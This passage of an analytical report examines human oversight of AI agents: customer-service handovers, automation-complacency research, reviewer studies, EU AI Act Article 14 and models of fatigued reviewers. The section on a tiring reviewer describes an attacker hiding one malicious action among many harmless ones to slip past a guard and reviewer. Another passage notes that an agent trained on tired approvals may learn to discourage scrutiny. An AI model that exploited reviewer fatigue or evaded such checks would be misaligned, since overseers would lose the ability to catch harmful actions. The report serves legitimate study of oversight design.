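The vendor and the operator both control the handover threshold. The vendor supplies the default behaviour, including how Fin recognises frustration, and the operator can add its own rules. Sher advises operators to have Fin hand over as soon as it detects frustration, which goes against the vendor's short-term interest. But a vendor also risks losing an operator whose customers hate the agent.

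Other cost estimates imply a stronger incentive. Gartner's *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (2024) puts the median cost of a contact at $13.50 with a person and $1.84 in self-service, a difference of $11.66. But Gartner (2026) expects generative AI to cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. An operator with cheap offshore staff would then save money by handing over more cases. If the vendor's fee also rose to $3, the vendor would lose three times as much from each handover as Fin loses now, so it would want fewer handovers while the operator would want more.

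### How many silent customers had a problem

Some operators have found failures among their billed or reported successes. In Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, a forum discussion from May 2024, one operator reported finding several resolutions by its bot in which the user had just left and the problem was clearly unsolved. Another said the pricing had a major flaw because it assumed that a customer who leaves no longer has a problem. A few complaints can't show how common this is, and Zendesk may have changed its method since.

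Surveys of callers give a better idea of the scale. ContactBabel found that 25% of callers had already tried and failed to solve their issue online. A chat system that did not check the phone records could have counted many of those attempts as contained. The figure leaves out customers who gave up before calling or never found a number to call. ContactBabel also reports that 18% of web chats now involve no human agent, up from 6% in 2020.

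The way a company sorts its conversations can hide these customers. Salesforce sorts those on its help site into resolutions, handovers and abandoned sessions, and counts a session as abandoned only if the customer leaves before asking a question. Someone who asks a question, gets a useless answer and leaves without comment would probably count as a resolution. Salesforce reports that its agent has resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on the site.

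An operator could estimate how many silent customers still have a problem by asking a sample of them. ContactBabel's figures imply that handling an email costs about $4.90, so 400 short exchanges would cost roughly $2,000. If 20% of those customers still had a problem, the sample would estimate the rate to within about four percentage points, provided that enough people replied. Checking every silent customer to reclaim fees would cost more than it recovered, since each fee is only $0.99. The sample is worth its cost because the operator can use it to judge whether the threshold is wrong.

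Contracts could require such checks. Mansfield advises buyers to write the definition of a resolution into the order, along with a way to verify the bills and a remedy if the reported rate doesn't match customers' experience. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* also predicts haggling over definitions. Customers have no part in that negotiation, although a stricter definition would often help them.

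### Klarna's partial reversal

Klarna, a buy-now-pay-later lender, is the best-known example of a company that cut human service and then restored some of it. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant developed with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its service chats, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time staff. Fortune (2024) reported that conversations averaged two minutes, down from 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit.

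The fall in repeat inquiries is the most useful of these figures, because customers with unsolved problems often come back. But repeat inquiries would also fall if customers gave up. Conversations are shorter partly because software takes the easier questions first.

In May 2025, after more than a year without hiring, Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said too much attention to cost had produced "lower quality". In PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, he says the company must make clear that "there will be always a human if you want". An analyst quoted by Customer Experience Dive attributed the change to customers' growing frustration with impersonal exchanges and limited access to human help. Klarna tested a group of remote workers who could log in when they chose,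 and hoped such workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents it hired through contractors.

Klarna kept automating customer service, though. By November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, and Siemiatkowski said it had saved $60 million. *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026* (2026), by the consultancy WhiteSight, puts the assistant's share of service chats at 80%, so the share left for human agents fell from a third to a fifth. Unless the total number of chats grew by more than two-thirds, staff handled fewer of them than before the reversal. Klarna's main concession was to promise that customers could talk to a person if they wanted to.

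The financial results are mixed. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reports that Klarna's service costs fell from $0.32 per transaction in early 2023 to $0.19 two years later. The comparison starts a year before the assistant's launch, so other savings may account for part of the fall. Total spending on customer service and operations has since risen, from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). Klarna (2026) reported $58 million for the second quarter of 2026, up 14% from $51 million, but revenue grew by 27%, so the company spent less on service for each dollar it earned.

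Klarna also says that customers are as satisfied with the assistant as with a human agent, and that satisfaction did not fall after the launch. If so, the assistant served most customers about as well as people did, and faster. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that many of Klarna's questions are simple and repetitive, and so ideal for AI, but she called the company "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment" because customers with complicated questions got generic answers. An average satisfaction score can stay level while a minority with difficult problems fares much worse, especially if people who give up don't answer the survey. None of Klarna's figures covers customers who asked for a person and failed to reach one, a gap much like the one left by robotaxi companies that withhold their intervention rates.

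According to Customer Experience Dive, by early 2026 Siemiatkowski was describing human help as a "VIP experience", with the assistant answering the easy questions. Klarna now recruits some of its most enthusiastic customers to work part-time in customer service. *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Charlie Mitchell, 2026) reports that customers' recommendation scores have gone "through the roof". Siemiatkowski still plans to reduce headcount and outsourcing in the long term.

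### The right to reach a person

Klarna can withdraw its promise at any time. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a U.S. bill that has not become law, would give customers a legal right to reach a person. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat whose office announced the Senate version, sponsored it with Jim Justice, a Republican. The House version followed (U.S. Congress, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, August 12, 2025).

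Legislation in Congress would require a company that uses AI for customer service to disclose it at the start of the contact and offer a transfer to a human agent in the United States, according to the legal commentary site Financial Services Perspectives. Under the Senate bill, the transfer would have to be immediate, according to a summary on Congress.wiki, an unofficial site. Most of the House bill's rules would take effect a year after the president signed it, according to the same site.

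The bill would therefore require companies to have a person in the country to take transfers, but it apparently sets no limit on how long the customer may wait after being transferred. ContactBabel puts the average wait for an answer at US contact centres at 74 seconds, and a company could comply with the bill by immediately moving customers from the AI agent into a much longer queue. California, by contrast, requires robotaxi companies to respond to first responders within 30 seconds.

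Queues are likely if operators do not hire more staff. Gartner predicts that rules on access to a person will increase the number of contacts staff handle by 30% by 2028, as customers skip the AI agent by default, and it warns of long waits where staffing falls short. In the example with the persistent setting, 30% more handovers would mean 312 instead of 240 and would cost the operator about $350 more per 1,000 chats. If the operator kept the same staff and they were already busy 85% of the time, their total workload would rise to 110% of their working hours, and the queue would keep growing. Many people in the queue would have simple questions that the software could have answered, and they would delay the customers who needed a person.

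The bill also appears to give the person no power to decide anything. A customer disputing a charge needs someone who can cancel it, and a representative who can only repeat the company's policy adds little to the software's answer. The software may even have more power than the person who takes over, since Salesforce sells an agent that can update orders. For driverless cars, German law addresses this problem by giving the technical supervisor the authority to approve a manoeuvre. An equivalent rule for customer service would require that the person who answers can grant a refund or correct an account, or can quickly reach someone who can.

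## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Giving a reviewer the power to decide achieves little if that person has stopped paying attention, doesn't know what has happened so far, or has lost the skill to judge it. Psychologists studied these problems long before AI agents existed, mostly in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms.

### Bainbridge's ironies

A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate everything possible. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that this leaves the operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not automate. Their main duties are to watch the automatic system and to take over when it fails.

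Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner when they take over, at a time when something is already wrong with the plant. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had gained by running the process by hand, which the next generation would never have done.

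Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators log their readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, much as a developer can click "yes" on the hundredth permission prompt without noticing what it says.

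Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, rather than keeping people in control in every case. This supports the safe stop for a car on a quiet street, but not for an aircraft, which has to keep flying.

The paper is more critical of graceful degradation. An automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault and so hide it until nobody can correct it, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Retries in software can hide faults in the same way. In the earlier example, the tool's first-attempt failures tripled while the share of completed tasks hardly changed.

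### The 1993 experiment

Bainbridge's paper was mainly an argument. Ten years later, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they considered the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In two experiments, forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

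The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, reliability stayed constant at a low or high level throughout the four 30-minute sessions. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people supervising an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. This can't be simply because good automation makes people lazy, since some of the constant routines were consistently poor. More likely, people learn what to expect from a system and settle into checking it at a certain rate, and a routine whose reliability changes every ten minutes keeps disturbing that habit.

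When participants only had to monitor, they detected the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They could therefore recognise the failures, but when they had three tasks to manage, they gave their attention to the steering and the fuel. A developer who approves an agent's commands while writing code has to divide their attention in a similar way. The result is weaker evidence that someone can watch one screen effectively for a whole shift, because each session lasted only about as long as Bainbridge's limit for effective watching.

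Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. This bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it, or to take a wrong action because the software recommended it. According to the review, training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The review found the bias in teams as well as individuals, so a second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake.

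### Inattention, lost context and lost skill

Supervising automation can cause inattention, loss of context, and loss of skill. Inattention can develop within half an hour. Loss of context, which psychologists call a loss of situation awareness, means not knowing the current state of the system, and it affects anyone who has not been following events. Loss of skill takes months or longer. Someone can have one of these problems without the others. For example, a skilled and alert engineer who joins an emergency call may not know what has been tried.

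Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Waymo's remote assistants answer within seconds and do not monitor a particular car, so they cannot become complacent about one the way the 1993 participants did. But they have not seen what happened in the minutes before a request, so they have to judge from the information that comes with it.

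How much context people lose depends partly on what they do with the time that automation frees. A review of driving studies, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that drivers who took up other tasks were less aware of the situation than people driving manually. This was true even with adaptive cruise control, which manages only the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports mixed findings on the mental effort of supervising a partly automated car. Some earlier studies found an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

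Nobody appears to have compared how the five substitutes for a check-in affect supervisors, but the research suggests which problem each substitute is most likely to worsen.

| Substitute | Effect it probably worsens most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Inattention | The small failures that might have alerted someone disappear from view |
| Graceful degradation | Inattention | The system compensates for a fault, so nothing looks wrong |
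| Safe stop | Loss of context | The person joins only after the machine has stopped |
| Return to base | Loss of skill | Pilots rarely practise bringing a drone home in difficult conditions |
| Automated approver | All three | The user stops judging actions, and may have to resume when the software hands back control |

A safe stop also makes the loss of context less dangerous, because the reviewer can look around before deciding. This helps only if the operator gives the reviewer enough time. Pressure to answer quickly, or a long queue of other stopped cars, removes much of the benefit.

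Pooling reviewers can improve their skill by giving each of them more practice with rare cases. Suppose each robotaxi meets one unusual situation a year, such as a flooded underpass. A car that runs around the clock needs about four safety drivers working 40 hours a week, and each would meet such a situation roughly once every four years. If remote assistants replace those drivers, a pool that keeps 70 on duty for 3,000 cars needs about 290 people, who would each handle about ten such situations a year, provided that the cars detect them and request help. The assistants get no practice at driving, which would matter if they ever had to steer a car.

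### How performance changes as automation increases

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two co-authors combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. People with more automation performed better while it worked and worse after it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.51 in normal operation across 16 experiments. It was −0.34 across nine experiments when people had to take over after a breakdown. The correlation after a breakdown was stronger, at −0.90, in experiments that compared a system that only analysed information with one that also chose the action. However, there were only six of these experiments, and not all of them measured performance after a breakdown.

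The researchers suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of what is happening. If they are right, people who supervise coding agents and robotaxis are likely to be badly prepared for a failure, because these systems choose nearly all of their own actions. A reviewer who picks from several options may be better prepared than one who only accepts or rejects the agent's choice.

Most of the 18 experiments used students, so the effect might not apply to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed nuclear power crews in a full simulator of their control room (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019). The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation. The study did not find the expected drop in workload or the expected decline in performance after a failure.

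In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, but objected to the design of the nuclear study. In the simulator, a valve failed while the automated system that helped the crew carry out procedures kept working. The awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the study might also have been too small to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings of how well they stayed in touch with the process did fit the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

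The objection about the valve matters for AI agents. In the San Francisco blackout, the traffic signals failed, but the cars' software could still handle most dark intersections. Automation that keeps working may well help people deal with an external fault like this. When the Cruise car dragged a woman, however, the fault was in its own software, which had lost track of her. An operator that trains its staff only with external faults will learn little about how they cope when the software is wrong.

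### People checking an agent's work

The study of 1,053 paid testers and Yan's experiment measured whether people stop an agent before it acts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people can find mistakes in work an agent has already done. Its three studies each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent operates a web browser and displays a record of its steps.

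In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the affected participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the official website.

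The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of its steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each format was used with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake, since a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent misread a page. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, developers make a similar mistake when they treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

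For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist and linked each item to the supporting evidence. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the new interface and four with the existing display. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the existing display (35 of 48 judgments correct) and 77% with the new interface (37 of 48).

| | Existing display | New interface |
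|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that they accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence in wrong answers they accepted (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence in correct answers they accepted (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Participants caught no additional mistakes with the new interface. The gain came entirely from the two correct answers that they had rejected with the existing display. They did find mistakes faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271.

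The change in participants' confidence may matter more. With the existing display, they were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones, so an operator could have sent the doubtful cases to a second reviewer. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. These figures come from only 11 wrongly accepted answers per interface, so a larger study could find a different result. Still, a plausible cause is that the researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so the reviewer saw a green tick when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement.

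A common piece of advice is to make automation more transparent. Slides hosted by NASA state that transparency can reduce the problems that arise when highly automated systems fail, because it supports situation awareness. That may be true of a display that takes its readings directly from the equipment, but a summary based on an agent's account of its own work can repeat the agent's mistakes and make them look as if somebody had checked them.

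Checking an answer took nearly four minutes, which costs about $1.84 at $30 an hour. If one answer in 20 were wrong and reviewers caught 54% of those, as in this study, checking every answer would save money only if a wrong answer cost more than about $68 on average. Reviewers might well catch fewer errors in ordinary use. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, and several said they would not go to that much trouble in daily life. Half the answers in the study were also wrong, and people who rarely find a mistake have less reason to keep looking.

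### Redesigning the reviewer's job

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in an August 2026 position paper that current agents make their supervisors worse at supervising, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users then approve out of habit, follow the work less closely, and do less of the work that would have maintained their ability to judge the agent's steps.

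The three authors draw much of their evidence from other fields or from short studies. They cite measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of losing concentration. Neither shows how well someone supervises an agent after six months. The clinical study in which doctors became worse at detecting tumours unaided is closer, but it still involved a different task. It is therefore reasonable to predict that people who supervise AI agents will lose skill, but this still needs a direct test.

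The paper proposes some remedies for agent developers to carry out and others for the organisations that use agents. To reduce inattention, an agent could finish a logical unit of work and present related changes together, so that the reviewer makes one considered decision instead of twenty quick ones. Employers could also schedule breaks and rotate people between tasks. To address loss of context, reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose between alternatives. To maintain skill, people would regularly do the underlying task without AI. Bainbridge similarly suggested giving plant operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical.

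Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output and recording whether the reviewer catches them. This remedy would also measure the reviewer's catch rate, which most operators don't know. Suppose one real action in 1,000 is harmful and the operator plants one error per 100 requests. After 10,000 requests, the reviewer has seen about ten harmful actions, some of which may never be discovered, and 100 planted errors, which are enough to estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. If each question to the reviewer costs $1, the test costs $100.

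Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Planted errors, or canaries, avoid most of this problem if reviewers find out straight after each answer that the error was a test. They might also improve attention, since participants in the 1993 study monitored better when they could not settle into a fixed expectation. But planted errors have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who learn to recognise the tests will pass them and still miss real dangers.

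Another proposal is to separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved, and to drop targets that reward output over scrutiny. A robotaxi company can do this by changing how it evaluates remote assistants, but a developer working alone with a coding agent cannot, because the person deciding whether the next command is safe also wants the feature finished.

The paper lists some drawbacks. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce their over-reliance on automation. Recording how long reviewers take and how often they disagree is a form of workplace surveillance, and it may stop working once reviewers know about it. For example, if an employer treats very fast approvals as a sign of inattention, reviewers can wait ten seconds before clicking.

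### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Even when people do adapt, they may do so by checking less. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced Claude Code users were more likely than new ones to let the agent run without manual approval.

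Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The three authors partly agree, but argue that an explanation helps only a reviewer with enough attention left to question it, and that it can increase misplaced trust. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports this argument. It also gives reason not to expect too much from the three authors' own proposals for better interfaces, because a carefully designed interface did not change the number of mistakes caught.

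The remaining objection is that agents will become so well aligned with human intentions that nobody has to supervise them. The paper answers that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that an agent trained on approvals from tired reviewers may learn to produce work that discourages scrutiny. This is a good reply to the claim that agents will need no oversight, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that a particular check-in is no longer worth its cost. That claim requires only that harmful actions become rare enough.

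### The same evidence on both sides

Anthropic and Mitchell's group both start from approval fatigue, and the group's position paper cites Anthropic's description of it. Both reject the usual arrangement, in which a busy person answers a constant stream of nearly identical questions. Anthropic concluded that software should answer most permission prompts, while Mitchell's group concluded that companies should redesign the reviewer's job.

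The two sides disagree about how much a good check-in could achieve, and neither has tested this properly. Anthropic's study of paid testers did not include reviewers who answer only a few well-chosen questions. Advocates of redesign propose remedies that have support from aviation and other fields, but there is little evidence that these make people better at catching an agent's mistakes.

Researchers could settle part of this with an experiment that plants the same errors in the work of three groups: one with frequent prompts, one with a redesigned check-in and one with an automated approver. About 250 planted errors per group would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 89%. To measure loss of skill, they would have to continue the experiment for months and sometimes ask participants to do the task without the agent.

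For now, the evidence favours removing routine check-ins where software catches more errors than people do, or where the machine can stop safely with little disruption. It favours redesigning check-ins where the reviewer has to catch mistakes that the software shares. If an agent misunderstands what the user wants, an automated approver that reads the same ambiguous instructions may misunderstand it too. Where the reviewer's job is to give permission, the operator's main choice is how well to design the check-in.

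### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk category includes software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone should get a loan. Most coding and customer service agents fall outside it.

The requirement does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, if the AI is in a product that EU safety law already covers.

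Under the Act, overseers should be able to watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and intervene or override it. The duty to stay aware of automation bias is the hardest to reconcile with the research. If training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, as the 2010 review concluded, a warning in the manual or an hour's course will probably not improve detection much. The participant who noticed that the agent was on the wrong website had a specific reason to doubt the answer but still accepted it.

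Overseers can more realistically watch for anomalies when they have no other work at the time. The 1993 participants did it well when monitoring was their only task, but few people can do it for eight hours alongside other duties. How people interpret output depends on the display, and a clearer display can make them more confident without making them more accurate.

The power to intervene is the easiest part of oversight to guarantee, because engineers can build a stop control and inspectors can test it. But a stop control helps only if the system can stop safely and the overseer realises in time that it must stop. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police list, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. This guards against one person's lapse, but less well against a misleading display that both people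 see.

Article 14 requires the supplier to make oversight possible, and a separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act. Neither sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could therefore have a well-designed screen, a certificate for every overseer and a working stop button while its staff approve almost everything.

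Regulators could close much of this gap by asking for measured results. A company would plant errors and report how many its overseers catch at the start and end of a shift, how many they catch when called in without warning, and whether they can still do the work unaided after six months. These tests would measure inattention, loss of context and loss of skill. If overseers caught only one error in seven, the company would have to change their work until they caught more. It could not replace them with an automated approver, as it could for a coding agent, because Article 14 requires human oversight.

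## Models of when an agent should ask a person

An operator that wants fewer but better check-ins has to decide which actions should require one. The cost rule in the first section applies to each question separately, but recent models are meant to account for how one question affects the next.

### A reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* models a coding agent whose proposed actions pass through a guard, a program that gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest to a reviewer. At first the reviewer catches every dangerous action. After C requests, a number the paper calls the reviewer's capacity, each further request lowers the catch rate by two percentage points until it reaches a floor of 20%. After ℓ requests, the catch rate is

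r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore reaches the floor after 65 requests.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalated it to a person or because a tired reviewer approved it. Escalating more actions makes the first mistake rarer but the second more common, so at some point further escalation can let more dangerous actions through.

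An example with invented numbers shows where that point lies. Let e be the share of actions that the guard escalates, and suppose that the reviewer's average catch rate over the day is 0.9 − 0.6e, which is close to 90% when requests are rare and 30% when the guard escalates everything. If the guard picks actions at random, the reviewer sees a share e of the dangerous actions and catches e(0.9 − 0.6e) of all dangerous actions. A guard that can sort actions by risk does better. Suppose that the riskiest share e of actions contains 1 − (1 − e)² of the dangerous ones, so that the riskiest half contains three-quarters of them.

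| Share of actions escalated | Reviewer's catch rate | Dangerous actions caught, random guard | Dangerous actions caught, sorting guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 19% | 33% |
| 57% | 56% | 32% | 45% |
| 75% | 45% | 34% | 42% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Safety peaks at 75% with the random guard and at about 57% with the sorting guard, which leaves out actions that are unlikely to be dangerous.

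The peak depends on how fast the reviewer tires. If the catch rate fell only to 60% instead of 30%, the random guard would have no peak, and escalating everything would be safest. The sorting guard would still have one, at 78%, because the last actions it escalates include almost no dangerous ones but still use up the reviewer's attention. An operator could get this gentler decline by hiring a second reviewer and halving each person's load. Together, the two reviewers would catch 63% of the dangerous actions at the peak, compared with 45% for one.

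*Oversight Has a Capacity* applied its formula to 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the safest guard escalated 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when everything was escalated. With a capacity of 50, the safest escalation rate rose to 72%. The paper also calculated the best policy for a reviewer who never tires, counting a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. That policy escalated almost everything, so the case for asking less often depends on the assumption that reviewers tire.

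An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the paper's simulation, when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard escalated 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. The lower rate helps only if the guard still escalates the malicious action, which a competent attacker would try to make look routine.

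### How much of this comes from people

None of the paper's evidence comes from human reviewers. The author labelled the 125 actions, and software and an AI model scored them. The fatigue curve is an assumption. To test whether reviewers agree on what is risky, the author had an AI model judge the actions with three different personalities. Agreement among the three was moderate, with the pragmatic one rating 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45. The paper states these limits and proposes a study with people as the next step.

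*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained to decide which images to classify itself and which to pass to a person who tires. The people are simulated, and their performance follows assumed curves based on the psychology of fatigue, improving during a short warm-up before it declines. If real reviewers are similar, an operator could also send them too few requests to get into practice.

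Experiments with people contradict the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24% with the best of four displays, one that stated the combined effect of the proposed action and the steps before it. Twelve decisions are too few to tire most people, so a fresh reviewer apparently catches between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests, depending on the prompt.

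The better display also took more effort to use. The median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and participants rated the workload much higher. If reviewers tire from effort rather than from the number of requests, a more informative prompt would help them catch more problems at first but tire them sooner. The sessions, at 12 decisions each, were too short to test this.

Evidence from longer periods is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made over seven months by 400 repeat reviewers. Reviewers approved 28% of the submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone.

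Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of how many defects the reviewers missed. The agents received updates during the period, and if their code improved, reviewers could reasonably approve more of it with fewer comments. If habituation is the cause, it developed over months, so a night's sleep would not reverse it. The models assume a different pattern, with Zhang and colleagues resetting their simulated people between sessions to represent overnight recovery.

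### Several agents and one person

One reason for an agent to ask less often is that questions tire the person answering them. Another is that a question from one agent delays the answers other agents are waiting for. Wang and colleagues, who described the two Codex agents waiting for the same person, model this delay but not fatigue.

In this model, each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, the agent can search old records, do work that does not need the answer, or wait. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching while it is pending. The manager is free in a given period with probability a and answers at most one question.

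The records may not contain the answer, so each failed search makes the next one less promising. Let p be the chance that the answer is there, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance starts at 30% and falls to 21% after one failure and about 4% after four.

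For an agent with no other work to do, the best policy has two thresholds. One applies while its question is pending and the manager is busy. The agent should search again as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c,

where c is the cost of a search, η the cost of the manager's time to answer, and w the cost of each period of delay. The expression in brackets is what a successful search saves, because the manager takes 1/a periods on average to become free. If η and w are both 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the agent should give up after five failed searches.

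The other threshold determines when to ask, and it also depends on the cost of interrupting the manager with a notification. With the same numbers, the agent should ask immediately if the notification costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after six if it costs 60. When this cost is low, the agent asks first and searches while it waits, withdrawing the question if it finds the answer. At higher costs, it searches first and asks only if those searches fail.

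An agent that has other work to do, such as comparing supplier prices, may need to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer. An agent with nothing else to do would lose that time, so it might as well search first. In one of the paper's examples, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when one unit of other work is added. Letting agents withdraw questions can also make them ask more while lowering the total cost. An operator that judges its agents by how rarely they ask would therefore reject some of the best policies.

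When one manager answers several agents, the order of the answers also matters, and scoring each task separately can't always give the best order. Suppose task A is urgent and its question can probably be answered from records, while task B is less urgent and its question probably can't. With only these two tasks, the manager should answer A first. If there is also a task C that needs the manager in any case, the manager should answer B first and let A's agent search the records, because the search will probably succeed and leave the manager free for C.

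Calculating the best policy for many agents takes too long, so Wang and colleagues approximate it from pairs of tasks. For each pair, they calculate how much the total penalty rises when the tasks share one person instead of having one each. For example, if two tasks can only wait, their delay penalties are 4 and 1 per period, and a person is free half the time, sharing adds 2 to the total because the less urgent task waits two extra periods. The policy adds these increases to the penalty for each possible decision and chooses the decision with the lowest total.

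In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this policy did 0.07% worse than the optimum on average. Always asking did 31% worse, and searching once before asking did 43% worse. The policy's advantage over one that ignored the other agents grew from about 2% with four tasks to 12% with 48. In the San Francisco blackout, there would have been a similar reason for cars that had to share remote assistants to take one another's delays into account.

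The researchers also ran 40 sets of four purchasing tasks, with one of OpenAI's models doing the work and a script playing the manager. The model made no mistakes. When the manager was rarely free and searching was expensive, the researchers' policy saved 11% compared with ignoring the other agents, although the saving varied widely between sets.

The simulated manager always answers correctly, so the model covers the delay from waiting for an answer but not the harm from a wrong one, such as the "No" that a remote assistant in Austin gave about a school bus. The agents never guess, so the model also does not cover an operator that reduces questions by letting its agents assume an answer. The model suits questions about what the user wants better than requests to approve a dangerous action, because users usually know what they want.

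### Where to check a long task

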